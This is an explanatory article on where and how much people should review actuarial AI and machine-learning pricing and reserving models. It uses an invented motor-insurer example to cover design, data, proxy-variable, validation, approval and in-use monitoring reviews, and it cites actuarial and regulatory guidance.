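# Human Oversight of AI in Actuarial Modelling: Where People Should Review a Model and How Much Review Is Enough

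## What does it mean for a person to oversee an actuarial AI model?

Human oversight of an actuarial AI model means that people can understand, check, correct or stop the model, and that they use this ability in practice. Actuaries estimate what an insurer's or a pension fund's promises will cost. An actuarial AI model is a machine-learning or generative model that does part of this work, such as setting prices or estimating future claims.

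Computers have done actuarial arithmetic for decades without raising much question about oversight. In the spreadsheet era, the actuary specified every method and assumption and the machine only calculated, according to *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a preprint by an author who builds actuarial AI tools. Starting in roughly the 2010s, machine-learning models set weights and combinations of inputs that no person had individually chosen. Since about 2024, insurers have also begun to use AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with several steps.

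### From a model's output to a premium or an account

Suppose a motor insurer's pricing model predicts that a driver will make 0.08 claims a year at an average cost of £4,000 each. The expected cost is 0.08 × £4,000 = £320. The insurer adds £130 for expenses, commission, reinsurance and profit, which brings the price to £450. Managers may then change this, perhaps to £430 to match a competitor. The customer never sees the model's estimate, but an error in it still affects the price. If the model puts expected costs 5% too low, the insurer loses about £16 a policy, or £8 million a year over 500,000 policies.

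Reserving means estimating the money an insurer must hold for claims that have happened but are not yet fully paid. Suppose an insurer has paid £40 million by December on this year's accidents, and in past years the final bill came to 1.6 times the amount paid by that point. The final bill should be £64 million, so the remaining £24 million goes into the balance sheet as a liability (before any discounting or safety margin). With a multiplier of 1.7, the liability is £28 million and the year's profit before tax is £4 million lower. Choosing the multiplier is harder than applying it, because the right multiplier changes when the claims department starts paying faster, even if the final cost stays the same.

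Capital is the assets an insurer holds above its reserves to absorb losses in bad years. EU rules aim for enough capital to cover all but the worst year in 200. A firm with its own capital model might simulate 100,000 possible years, rank them by loss and set the requirement at the 500th-largest loss. The firm and its supervisor compare this requirement, which is not itself a liability, with the assets left over once the liabilities are covered.

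An insurer that waits for results to expose a bad model can wait a long time, and how long depends on what the model estimates. *Who Signs the Opinion?* puts the delay at a year for a mispriced policy and up to a decade for an under-reserved portfolio. A year seems optimistic for liability insurance, where claims take years to arrive. Results may never show whether a 1-in-200 estimate was right, since no insurer has 200 comparable years of experience.

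### What a reviewer can see inside the model

How far a person can check such figures depends on the type of model that produced them. The International Actuarial Association (IAA), which brings together the profession's national bodies, published its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in 2025 as a non-binding educational paper. The framework divides models into three families by how easily a person can explain them to the public.

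In the first family, a reviewer can see the whole calculation. The standard example is the generalised linear model (GLM), the traditional pricing model. A motor GLM typically multiplies a base figure by a series of factors. For example, £200 for a reference driver, multiplied by 1.6 for drivers under 25, gives the £320 above. A reviewer can reproduce any customer's figure with a calculator and ask whether 1.6 is a sensible number.

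The second family includes neural networks and gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which add up the results of many small decision trees. A person can find out which inputs matter most in these models, but cannot easily trace how a model calculated one customer's figure. An analyst could print every tree in a GBM and add up the results by hand, but with several hundred trees this would explain very little.

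In *From bias to black boxes*, du Preez, Bennet and colleagues (2024) trained a GBM to predict drivers' gender from other details in a synthetic motor dataset, then ranked the inputs by how much each contributed. On unseen data the model reached an AUC of 92%, which means that, given a random woman and a random man, it would score the woman as more likely to be female about 92 times in 100. Marital status, age, claim-free years and credit score were among the inputs that helped predict gender, so a reviewer can see that deleting gender from a pricing model may not remove its influence. But such a ranking doesn't explain why a particular driver pays £450, and because the data is synthetic, the 92% illustrates the method rather than describing real drivers.

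Models in the third family are those where neither the importance of the inputs nor the calculation is easy to explain. IAA puts large language models (LLMs) and image recognition here. An insurer might use an LLM to pull the type of injury from thousands of claim notes and feed it to a reserving model. Any mistakes the LLM made would look like ordinary data there.

The boundaries between types of model are loose. The IAA notes that a decision tree with one split is transparent, while one with thousands of splits takes considerable effort to explain. An insurer also gains little by arguing that its GLM is not AI. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, points out in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that insurance law already expects proportionate governance of mathematical models,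 whether or not they are AI.

EIOPA also accepts that insurers will sometimes use systems that nobody can fully explain, for example to process text or images. Where no suitable alternative exists, it lets the insurer compensate with other measures, such as human oversight. This is slightly odd, because the insurer relies most on reviewers when they have the least information. It can work if the reviewer checks things outside the calculation, for example by reading a sample of the claim notes or comparing predictions with results. The IAA likewise suggests that actuaries may need to focus more on input data and outcomes for AI than for traditional models.

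### Oversight, validation, monitoring and governance

A model of any family goes through much the same stages, which together make up its lifecycle:

1. Design: choosing the purpose and the type of model.
2. Data: gathering and cleaning past policies and claims.
3. Training: fitting the model to the data.
4. Validation: testing by qualified people who did not build it.
5. Approval: deciding whether the model may go into use.
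6. Use: turning outputs into prices, reserves or capital figures.
7. Monitoring: comparing results with expectations.
8. Change: retraining or altering the model.
9. Retirement: taking it out of service.

People can exercise oversight at any of these stages, but official and academic definitions of the word differ. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines it fairly narrowly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and concentrates on the period before an output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood, in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), would call most of this "control", their word for operational action before or during use to prevent a failure. They define oversight as review after the fact or policy and governance work, and hold that it prevents harm only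 if someone also has a control to act with.

Their distinction is a useful warning that an actuary who reads a monthly report but cannot suspend the model is only watching it. For actuarial models, though, a broad definition of oversight that includes both ideas is more practical. Someone may have a reserving result for weeks before it reaches the accounts, so "real time" means little there. A pricing engine responds to a website in under a second, which leaves no time for a person to intervene.

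A motor pricing model that goes live in January illustrates the differences between validation, monitoring, governance and oversight. Before launch, people who did not build the model test it on unseen data and record the evidence, which is independent validation. From January, a program monitors the model without human involvement by dividing actual claims by the claims the model expected (the A/E ratio). In June, the ratio for drivers under 25 reaches 1.12. Under the firm's rules, which are part of its governance, any ratio above 1.10 goes to a named manager who may withdraw the model. Oversight starts when the manager looks at the ratio, works out whether it reflects bad luck, a changed market or a fault, and then either acts or decides to leave the model alone and can explain why.

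EDPS worries that firms will test too little because they assume people will catch the faults later, and it insists that oversight should complement good design rather than compensate for bad design. EIOPA is willing to let oversight "compensate", but the two positions do not conflict, because EIOPA is writing about systems that are hard to explain and EDPS about systems that do not work well enough. A careful reviewer may help when a system is hard to explain, but when it does not work well enough, firms need a better model.

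Merely appointing an overseer does not achieve much either. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues, EDPS lists four things an overseer needs: a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. An actuary whose bonus depends on the launch date could have the first three but lack the fourth.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

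A person can oversee an actuarial AI model more or less closely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) discuss the usual labels, which are human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Define Human Oversight Points*, New Zealand guidance from the AI Forum, uses "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it, and "on the loop" to mean that people watch the system in real time. "In command" is broader and covers how an organisation uses and evaluates the system over time. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) criticise academia, government and industry for using such terms inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer.

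Approving each output suits reserving, because an insurer may produce a few dozen reserve figures a quarter and an actuary can review every one before it enters the accounts. Online motor quotes can run to millions, so a person can instead supervise the running system, with power to correct or suspend it. The drawback is that by the time anyone notices a fault, the insurer has sold policies at the wrong price and will generally have to honour them.

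Limits set in advance apply as fast as the model runs. An insurer might block any renewal increase above 20%, or send every car worth more than £100,000 to a human underwriter. But Manheim and Homewood point out that somebody must have foreseen the situations where the limits are needed. A cap on increases, for example, does not stop a model from setting premiums too low. Manheim and Homewood also criticise approval where the person's job is merely to pass a predetermined result, which in their view adds only "a veneer of human oversight".

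Pricing actuaries can also approve the model itself, rather than its individual outputs. A GLM's factors may fit on a few pages, and someone who has approved those pages has in effect approved every quote the model will give, barring a fault in the data or in the software that applies the factors. A GBM has no comparably short list of factors, so its reviewer has to rely on samples and summaries.

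### Who does the overseeing

Insurers commonly divide this work into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that builds and uses the model. It includes the model owner, who is accountable for the model throughout its life and whom IAA makes responsible for deciding when to retrain, update or retire it. The second line is risk management and compliance, which set rules, challenge the first line's work and usually carry out independent validation. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two lines followed the firm's rules but does not rebuild the model. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for the firm's use of AI, and IAA wants directors to know enough about AI to fulfil that responsibility.

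All of this also applies when an insurer buys a model from a vendor, because EIOPA still holds the insurer responsible. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) welcomed EIOPA's clarification of roles, which covers the actuarial function, compliance and audit, and allows for an AI officer or committee.

The scheme requires more staff than many insurers have. In a firm too small for formal model risk management, the IAA notes, internal audit may take on some second-line duties, which leaves nobody independent to audit them. Actuaries also serve on the development team, the validation team and the committee that gives final approval. Knowing that an actuary has reviewed a model is therefore of little use without knowing which actuary it was and whether the same person chose the assumptions.

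### The signed opinion

Many countries also require a named individual to answer for the result, a role a committee cannot fill. In the United States, an appointed actuary signs a yearly statement of actuarial opinion. Switzerland has a "responsible actuary", and Ghana requires insurers to appoint an actuary approved by its National Insurance Commission. *Who Signs the Opinion?* concludes after surveying such rules that the law everywhere names a person rather than a process. By the paper's own account, this fits those three countries better than the EU, where the provision it cites requires an effective actuarial function.

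One reason to require a signature is that policyholders cannot verify that an insurer's reserves are adequate, and supervisors cannot redo every calculation. Reserving errors surface so slowly that a weak insurer may take on new customers for years before it suffers in the market. Another reason is the problem of many hands, which arises when a dozen people have worked on a number and each can blame someone else. A signature makes one person responsible, and that person could lose the right to practise.

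The actuary who signs an opinion never does all the work alone, and professional standards allow reliance on others. Much of the work in reserving is mechanical, since the same payment history and multipliers always give the same answer. Judgement is needed to choose the multipliers and to weigh one method's result against another's. *Who Signs the Opinion?* proposes a sensible test of what a signature covers. The signature has substance only for work that the actuary did, or reviewed well enough to adopt its judgements as their own, and is a formality for the rest. The test applies to both a junior colleague's work and a machine's, though AI agents may make it harder to pass.

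Signatures also leave gaps in oversight. The EU's actuarial function gives an opinion on an insurer's overall underwriting policy, but giving that opinion does not mean accepting personal responsibility for a single GBM and the prices it produces. The firm has to arrange most of the oversight of such models itself.

The IAA advises such a firm to keep people involved at every stage of the lifecycle, in proportion to the risk. A chief actuary with forty models and three experienced reviewers needs more specific guidance. They must decide where in a model's life people should review it, given what a reviewer can see and still change at each stage, and how much review is enough for the harm the model could do. More review will not make up for reviewing in the wrong place. For example, five actuaries can check a reserve calculation line by line and all miss that the data extract left out a month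 of claims.

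## Where should people review a model before it is used?

People should review a model at five stages before it is used: design, data, training, validation and approval. Evidence that is easy to see at one stage is often gone by the next, so firms set review points where a named person must examine the work and decide whether it continues.

The example throughout is an invented motor insurer, and all its figures are made up. It has 200,000 policies, 10,000 of them held by drivers under 25. It sets prices with a GLM and wants to switch to a GBM.

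### Design

Design review takes little effort because reviewers only have a proposal to read. The model owner writes the proposal, and a senior pricing actuary and someone from risk management challenge it. They decide what the model is for, what it will predict, how much it may do without human involvement and what counts as success.

In the example, the owner proposes a GBM that predicts next year's claims cost for each private car. The reviewers rule out using it for reserving or for vans, which are scarce in the insurer's data. They also object to the training target, the amount paid within 12 months of each accident, which the developers had chosen because it is easy to extract. Serious injury claims take years to settle, so the reviewers ask for an estimate of each claim's final cost instead.

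Later tests would probably miss this mistake. A validator who compared the predictions with payments at 12 months would find a close match, since both leave out the same money. IAA describes a similar real case in health care, in which an algorithm used health spending as its target and referred people of colour to specialised care less often than white patients. Communities of colour spent less on health care partly because they had worse access to it, so low spending did not mean good health. The mathematics was sound, and only someone who questioned the target could have found the problem.

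The International Actuarial Association (IAA) also places the choice of how much to automate at this stage. The reviewers let the GBM quote alone when its price is within 25% of the GLM's, and send all other cases to an underwriter. If 3% of renewals fell outside that range, underwriters would receive 6,000 cases a year, or about 24 each working day, so the reviewers also ask whether the underwriting team can handle them. The GBM is not allowed to retrain itself, so every new version has to come back for review. The choice of how much to automate also affects testing. The IAA's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) says that a model that makes underwriting decisions alone will probably need a different testing standard from one that informs an underwriter.

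The Actuaries Institute's *Check Your AI*, an article by the actuarial academic Fei Huang, lists ethical questions for each stage of a model's life. At this stage, she asks whether the objective weighs customers' welfare and social equity as well as profit, and whether the firm has written down its risk tolerances and success criteria. The insurer's criteria require the ratio of actual to expected claims (A/E) to be between 0.95 and 1.05 for the whole book, and between 0.85 and 1.15 for any group of 10,000 policies or more. Writing these criteria down before there are any results stops the developers from choosing tests that their model happens to pass.

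The record of this review is the start of a "model card", a structured summary that the International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) recommends. The card records the model's objective, the customers it covers, its limitations and whether the developers used a tool such as ChatGPT to help build the model.

### Data

The data reviewer should know the systems the data came from, because errors are hard to spot from the extract alone. IAA makes the model owner responsible for approving how the firm defines and uses the data. In practice, the owner will rely on a data steward or an experienced person from policy administration or claims. The reviewer checks that the data is current, complete, traceable to its source, representative of the customers the model will affect, and consistent over time. IAA's example of an inconsistency is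 a field whose definition has changed.

In the example, a reviewer charts the field "years licensed" by month and sees that the average for drivers under 25 drops from 4.6 to 3.1 in June 2021. She asks the web team, who explain that the quote form used to ask when the driver first held any licence, including a learner's, but since June 2021 has asked when they passed their test. A 20-year-old who got a learner's licence at 17 and passed at 19 would be recorded as 3 under the old question and 1 under the new one. Both values are plausible, so an automatic check for impossible values would miss the change.

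If nobody corrected this, the GBM would group drivers who really had three years' experience with others who had only one, and would charge the experienced ones too much. A later test might show slightly odd results for new drivers, but it would not lead anyone to the cause, a web form from 2021, so this review is the only realistic chance to find it.

The International Actuarial Association's *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2018) does not require an actuary who finds a fault to pursue it if it is unlikely to affect the results materially. If the fault does matter and the actuary cannot resolve it, they should consider declining the work, changing the task or getting better data, or doing the work as well as possible and disclosing the fault. This is a model standard, which binds actuaries only where their own standard-setter adopts it.

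Here the insurer holds test dates for most of its older customers and can rebuild the field for them. The IAA warns that removing incomplete records can introduce bias, so the reviewer keeps the remaining records and marks the field as missing, which many GBM programs can handle. If the insurer asked for test dates only at renewal, for example, deleting the incomplete records would remove the young drivers who left after one year, who may differ from those who stayed.

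She also has to decide what to do about data from 2020 and 2021, when lockdowns kept many cars off the road. IAA raises the same problem for deaths during the pandemic, where keeping or adjusting the data may affect the result. Neither choice is obviously correct, so the reviewer needs to record her reasons in a "data card", along with the sources, the period covered, the known faults and the steps taken to fix them.

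### Training and proxy variables

During training, the developers choose variables and settings and try many versions of the model. A pricing actuary who is not doing the fitting then reviews which variables the developers want to keep and how they arrived at their preferred version.

Some variables may be proxies, meaning they carry information about a characteristic the insurer does not intend to use. The testing paper lists postcode, occupation, income, education and marital status among the possible proxies. Occupation, for instance, can partly reveal gender, because most nurses are women and most construction workers are men. Huang also cites research by Citizens Advice, a British charity, into a possible "ethnicity penalty" in insurance prices.

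The GBM in the invented example uses a neighbourhood score that the insurer buys from a data company. The company says the score measures how settled local households are, but will not disclose the formula. The actuary suspects that the score stands in for ethnicity. She can't test this by comparing customers directly because the insurer does not record their ethnicity. This difficulty is common, and the IAA acknowledges that insurers need to know the protected characteristic to be confident that no discrimination has occurred.

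The actuary uses census figures for each area and has the developers train the model with and without the score. Removing the score lowers the average price by £22 in the tenth of areas with the largest ethnic minority populations. Accuracy hardly changes. The tenth of policies that the GBM ranks as riskiest account for 24.1% of claims costs with the score and 23.9% without it.

The £22 does not prove discrimination. Claims may be higher in those areas, and an area's average is weak evidence about any one customer. But the insurer would find it hard to defend a variable that has this effect on prices and adds so little accuracy. Under the EU definition that IAA quotes, a seemingly neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A program can calculate the £22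 and the accuracy lost by dropping the score, but people have to decide whether the score is necessary. In the example, the actuary recommends dropping it and the model owner agrees. If dropping it had made the model much less accurate, the approval committee would have made the decision.

Dropping a variable may not be enough, because other inputs can carry the same information, as du Preez and colleagues found with gender. The actuary therefore compares prices from a model retrained without the score. Setting the score to zero in the old model would not show whether a retrained model would use postcode in its place.

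There is some disagreement about when people should review a model. In *How can model governance capture value from AI in insurance?*, Lim recommends starting with quick statistical tests, then asking whether the predictions make sense, and assessing business value last, so that people review only models that already predict well. Lim is an actuary who headed the Australian branch of a firm selling AI to insurers, so he has an interest in fast development, but his argument is reasonable. Huang asks about discriminatory inputs before any modelling begins. Her order seems better for proxies, because a proxy often predicts well and an early accuracy test gives developers a reason to keep it. Reading through a list of 60 variables takes an afternoon, and there is no benefit in delaying it.

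Lim's order works well for the rest of the training review. The first test is usually cross-validation. The developers might split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The actuary can then check, as Lim suggests, whether the main drivers of the price are similar in every run. If vehicle age matters most in one run and hardly at all in another, the model may be fitting noise.

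The reviewer should also ask how many versions the developers tried. If they tried 200 and kept the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck, and the reviewer can't tell from the finished model that the other 199 existed. The record should therefore include the approaches and settings the developers compared, the variables they rejected, and the reasons for their final choice. After reading the record, the reviewer either passes the model on for validation or sends it back.

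### Validation

A validator tests the finished model. Under the actuarial standard, this means assessing whether the model reasonably fits its purpose and meets its specification, and whether someone can reproduce its results or explain any differences. In the example, the validator rebuilds the GBM from the recorded data and settings and gets the same prices.

She then tests it on claims from 2024 and 2025. The developers trained the model on 2019 to 2023 and never had the later years, which makes this an "out-of-time" test. They had run their own test on a random fifth of the 2019 to 2023 policies, and the A/E ratio for drivers under 25 was a reassuring 1.01. The validator also runs the old GLM on the same later years. These are the results for 2025, and those for 2024 look similar:

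| Group | Actual claims | GBM expected | GBM A/E | GLM expected | GLM A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (10,000 policies) | £7.2m | £6.0m | 1.20 | £6.9m | 1.04 |
| Everyone else (190,000) | £56.4m | £57.3m | 0.98 | £56.2m | 1.00 |
| Whole book | £63.6m | £63.3m | 1.00 | £63.1m | 1.01 |

Across the whole book, the GBM does very slightly better than the GLM. But it underpredicts by £1.2 million for the young drivers, or £120 a policy, and offsets most of this by overpredicting for everyone else.

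The validator has to consider whether this is due to chance. The typical chance variation in an A/E ratio is roughly √((1 + c²) ÷ n), where n is the number of claims and c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. The GBM expected about 1,200 claims from young drivers. If c is 2, the typical variation is √(5 ÷ 1,200), or about 6.5%. The GBM's ratio of 1.20 is above 1.00 by about three times that amount, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The GLM's 1.04 is well within the range expected from chance.

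She traces the fault to the telematics box, a device that records how someone drives. Young customers used to choose whether to have one, and the careful drivers tended to say yes. In January 2024, the insurer made the box compulsory for everyone under 25. Having one was no longer a sign of careful driving, but the GBM still gave a discount for it. The GLM does not use the box. Nobody could have found this fault in the data up to 2023, because all of it was correct, and the developers' random sample came from the same years.

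A validator will usually also try unusual cases where the model has little data, such as a 17-year-old with a very powerful car. She might also change an input slightly to see whether the price jumps. Fairness tests need some adaptation for pricing. The measures in the testing paper include the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often different groups get a favourable outcome. This works for decisions to accept or decline a customer, but a price is a number, so someone has to choose what counts as "favourable". Comparing A/E ratios between groups is often more informative.

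At the end of the review, the validator reports what failed and recommends whether the firm should accept the model, limit its use or reject it. The report should list every failure, including those the developers later fixed.

### What makes validation independent

The International Actuarial Association's standard and AI framework together call only for qualified validators who did not build the model. These criteria are fairly easy to meet, since a colleague who sits beside the developers and reports to the same manager could qualify.

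The US banking regulators' model risk guidance goes further, as reviewers need enough authority to influence changes to the model, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. This guidance replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which IAA cites as a reference. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards even for banks, but an insurer can still give its reviewers this authority. In the example, the validator works in risk management rather than pricing. She chooses her own tests, has access to the source data, and can take her findings to the committee without asking the head of pricing.

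A validator can also lose independence during a project. Lim wants responsibility for evaluation to be separate from development, but he also recommends giving developers feedback while they build. This feedback saves time, but after six months of suggesting improvements, a validator may be testing her own ideas. She can reduce the problem by reporting faults and leaving the fixes to the developers, or the firm can give the final test to someone new.

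Both IAA documents allow less than full independence where full independence would impose a burden "disproportionate to the model risk", but neither gives a threshold. A spreadsheet that allocates a small travel budget would probably qualify for the exception, and a GBM that prices policies with £63 million of annual claims would not. For models in between, a colleague could check a part they did not build, or an outside consultant could spend a few days on the riskiest part. Either way, the firm should record why it accepted a less independent review.

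The exception compares the burden of independent validation with the risk of the model, so a high-risk model still needs independent validation even when the firm finds it inconvenient. Some firms will be tempted to use the exception simply because they are short of staff. Actuarial Post's *Good project management is key to your validation success* reports that 56% of participants in a market review by the consultancy LCP agreed that there were too few suitable candidates for validating capital models. The standard is under revision, so the wording of the exception may change. Martin (2026), in *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*, asked for final comments by 29 May 2026.

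### Approval

For high-risk models, the IAA suggests that a governance committee give final approval once the developers have resolved any exceptions found in validation. The committee might include the chief actuary, the chief risk officer and the heads of pricing, compliance, IT and marketing. Its members decide whether the firm should use the model for its proposed purpose, relying on the earlier reviewers' findings rather than checking any calculations themselves.

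The committee can also find problems that people notice only when they combine what they know. In the example, the head of marketing, who had not heard about the telematics box, mentions a spring campaign that the validator had not heard about. The campaign should bring in 5,000 more drivers under 25, and at £120 each, the GBM's error would cost another £600,000 a year. The loss could easily be larger, because customers on price comparison sites pick the cheapest quote, so the insurer would sell most where its price was furthest below the true cost.

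The committee must also ask whether the GBM is worth having, since the GLM is easier to explain and already works. Lim suggests estimating, for example, how much the insurer would gain by avoiding or repricing the 2% of risks that the model rates worst, which here would be 4,000 policies. He warns that the estimate should exclude gains that come merely from charging more and allow for customers who leave when prices rise.

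The committee approves the GBM on three conditions:

1. The GLM goes on pricing drivers under 25 until the developers retrain the GBM without the telematics box and the validator repeats her test.
2. Before launch, IT runs 5,000 past quotes through the live pricing software and confirms that the prices match those of the approved model.
3. After launch, the model owner reports A/E ratios by age group every month.

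Approving the model with the first condition is consistent with the International Actuarial Association's (IAA's) advice to resolve exceptions before approval, because young drivers are outside the GBM's scope from the day of launch. If the committee had let the GBM price them while the developers promised a fix within six months, it would have approved a known fault. The second condition addresses the separate risk that the software may apply a sound model wrongly. That risk is a good reason to review the interface between the model and other systems at approval, which is where the IAA's list of lifecycle stages puts it.

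The committee should record which version of the model it approved, the conditions of approval, who approved the model, and who will confirm that the conditions are met. The version matters because developers often keep making small changes after validation. The International Actuarial Association's documentation paper recommends logging who made and who authorised each change, with sign-off before every deployment, update or fix.

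### Which checks software can do

Software can carry out a large share of this work, and will usually do so faster and more consistently than a person. The two kinds of work at each stage divide roughly as follows:

| Stage | Software can | A person has to |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Confirm that the proposal is complete | Decide whether the target measures the right thing |
| Data | Flag missing values and sudden shifts | Find out why a field shifted and choose a remedy |
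| Training | Run cross-validation and rank the variables | Decide whether a variable is justified |
| Validation | Calculate A/E ratios and compare models | Choose the groups to test and explain a failure |
| Approval | Compare live prices with the approved model's | Accept, limit or refuse the risk |

Someone who knows the business has to decide which unusual groups are worth investigating. A program could test every combination of age, area and vehicle, but with 1,000 groups, about 50 would fall outside the normal range of variation by chance even if the model were perfect. In the example, a program could have flagged the drivers under 25, but a person had to connect them with a change in the insurer's rules on telematics boxes.

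Once someone has found an error, the firm can often automate the search for similar ones. After June 2021, the insurer could set up a program to flag any field whose average moves sharply from one month to the next, though a person would still need to phone the web team.

### When a vendor withholds the model's workings

The insurer may instead buy the GBM from a vendor that keeps the trees and training data secret. The IAA does not expect a vendor to follow the same framework as an insurer, but the actuary still has to confirm that the vendor's governance is good enough for the purpose.

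Review is most useful before the insurer signs the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. A vendor who will not disclose how the model works may still disclose what the model predicts, which variables it uses, which years and countries the training data covers, and what the vendor's own validation found. The insurer can also negotiate for audit rights, notice of new versions, and permission to send large batches of test quotes, which most of the tests below require.

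The validator can test the vendor's model on the insurer's own past policies. She sends the vendor the details of the 2024 and 2025 policies without the claims, gets back the predictions, and calculates the same A/E ratios as before. This would reveal the underpricing of young drivers just as clearly, because she found it using only predictions and claims. She also needs to know when the vendor's training data ends. If the vendor had trained the model on data from those years, perhaps through a shared industry database, the results would look better than they should.

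She can also send 10,000 pairs of quotes that are identical except for the postcode and see how much the price changes. Or she can build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, an approach Lim mentions for AI models in general. A GLM fitted to the vendor's prices might account for 90% of the variation in them. That would show the insurer roughly how the vendor's model usually behaves, though the worst errors could well be in the other 10%.

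No matter what she does, the validator can't find a changed definition in the vendor's training data or learn how many versions the vendor tried. The same limits apply when an insurer buys a single input. The actuary could measure the neighbourhood score's effect on prices well enough to drop the score, but she could never have explained to a customer why theirs was high.

The insurer can respond by limiting what the model does. It might let the vendor's model adjust the GLM's price by no more than 10%, or use it only to select cases for an underwriter. The International Actuarial Association's testing paper says a model may not be appropriate for actuarial work if nobody can meaningfully understand or validate the reasons for its outputs. If a vendor refuses both to allow test quotes and to say which years of data the model was trained on, the committee has almost no evidence and should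 reject the model.

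## Where should people review a model once it is in use?

People should review a model in use when it produces an unusual output, when the firm checks its performance, when something goes wrong, when someone wants to change it, and when the firm considers retiring it. Before launch, each stage of the project ends with a review, but a model in use has no such stages, so the firm has to decide in advance what will trigger a review.

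*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists events that should prompt a review, including changes to the model, breaches of performance thresholds and significant changes in the data. From 1 May 2027, the guideline applies to the insurers and banks that OSFI supervises. It leaves the thresholds and deadlines to each firm.

The motor insurer might choose the arrangements below. By now the retrained GBM has passed validation and prices drivers under 25 as well.

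| Review point | Trigger | Reviewer | Possible actions | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual quotes | GBM price more than 25% from the GLM's | Underwriter | Accept, override, ask for more information | One working day |
| Performance monitoring | Monthly report or a breached threshold | Pricing actuary, reporting to the model owner | Wait, investigate, adjust prices, limit the model | Ten working days to explain a breach |
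| Incidents and complaints | Faulty data, software failure, disputed price | Duty pricing manager; for complaints, a complaint handler and an actuary | Switch to the GLM, correct prices, pay refunds | Two hours to decide on a switch; two weeks for a complaint |
| Changes and retraining | Proposed change or new vendor version | Validator, then the approval committee if the change is material | Approve, limit, reject | Four weeks, always before release |
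| Retirement | Repeated breaches, too many overrides, a better model | Approval committee | Retire, keep as a fallback, extend with limits | Three months |

The deadlines differ because some errors cost money faster than others. A faulty data feed can misprice hundreds of policies a day, while a model that is slowly getting worse leaves time for a proper investigation.

### Individual quotes

About 24 cases a day go to an underwriter because the two models disagree. She can accept the GBM's price, replace it with her own (an override) or ask the customer for more information. A customer on a price comparison site won't wait much longer than a day. She has more time for renewals if the insurer prepares them a few weeks ahead.

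These checks are good at finding faults that affect one customer. For example, the GBM may treat a home-built kit car as an ordinary saloon, or a customer may type a car's value as £150,000 instead of £15,000.

Reviews of individual quotes are a poor way to find systematic errors, which push the prices of a whole group in the same direction. Suppose the GBM overestimates claims costs for drivers under 25 by about 9%. That error will rarely take a price past the 25% limit, so most of these quotes never reach an underwriter. The insurer also asks an actuary to read a random sample of 300 quotes each month. Young drivers make up 5% of the book, so the sample contains about 15 of them, all of which may look reasonable. The actuary can't tell by looking at a quote that an expected cost of £760 should have been £700, because correct figures for young drivers range from perhaps £400 to £2,000.

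To find the error, someone has to add up the model's predictions for thousands of policies and compare the total with actual claims. Tracking only those 15 drivers would not help, because if one young driver in ten makes a damage claim each year, they should make one or two claims between them whether or not the model is right. Reading more quotes would not help much either, because the actuary would still judge each price by her sense of what is normal, which comes partly from the model's own past prices.

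### Overrides and later training data

An insurer can learn about the model from each override if it records the override properly. The record should include the model version, the model's price, the underwriter's price, and the underwriter's name and reason. The insurer can add later whether the customer bought the policy and what they claimed. Some systems overwrite the model's price with the final one, so nobody can work out afterwards which was more accurate.

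Each month the model owner sorts the overrides by reason. If underwriters overrode 150 prices and 40 were for cars with modified engines, the GBM is probably missing a variable. The owner can ask the developers to add it, and can send all quotes for modified cars to an underwriter in the meantime. OSFI mentions excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model. A low number of overrides is harder to interpret, since the underwriters may agree with the GBM or may have stopped questioning it.

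The International Actuarial Association suggests using feedback to update the training data, but underwriters' overrides can distort that data. A model trained on the prices customers were charged would learn to imitate the underwriters, including their errors. Training on claims avoids this problem but leaves a less obvious one, because the insurer has no claims data for customers it turned away.

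Suppose 1,000 people with modified cars ask for a quote. Half are careful drivers who cost £600 a year on average, and half are risky drivers who cost £1,200, so the average is £900. The underwriters are good at their job and turn away 400 of the risky drivers. The 600 who remain cost an average of £700:

(500 × £600 + 100 × £1,200) ÷ 600 = £700

The next GBM estimates that modified cars cost £700. The better the underwriters were at spotting bad risks, the safer these cars look in the data. If the insurer then decides that underwriters no longer need to review them, it will attract all 1,000 drivers and lose £200 on each, or £200,000 a year.

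Marking these cases in the data warns the developers that claims are missing, though it does not recover them. The developers can then recommend that underwriters keep reviewing modified cars, or look for an outside source, such as pooled industry claims, that includes the drivers the insurer refused.

### Actual against expected claims

The monthly report compares actual with expected claims for each group. To keep the report quick, the insurer counts only damage claims, which drivers usually report within days. *Model Validation and Monitoring in Personal Lines Pricing* (Berry, Hemming and colleagues, 2009) tested monitoring methods on fully developed claims data and warned that incomplete data is a bigger problem for claims models than for models of whether a customer will buy. If an actuary compares an incomplete set of claims with a full year's prediction, the model will seem to overcharge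 everyone.

The GBM expects 1,000 damage claims from young drivers in its first year, and 920 occur, which gives an A/E ratio of 0.92. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, which is the usual starting assumption for counts of independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. Here that is about 32, so 920 is about 2.5 standard deviations low. If the ratio had been 0.92 all year, the evidence would have built up like this:

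| Months of claims | Expected | Actual | A/E | Standard deviations below expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 230 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 920 | 0.92 | 2.5 |

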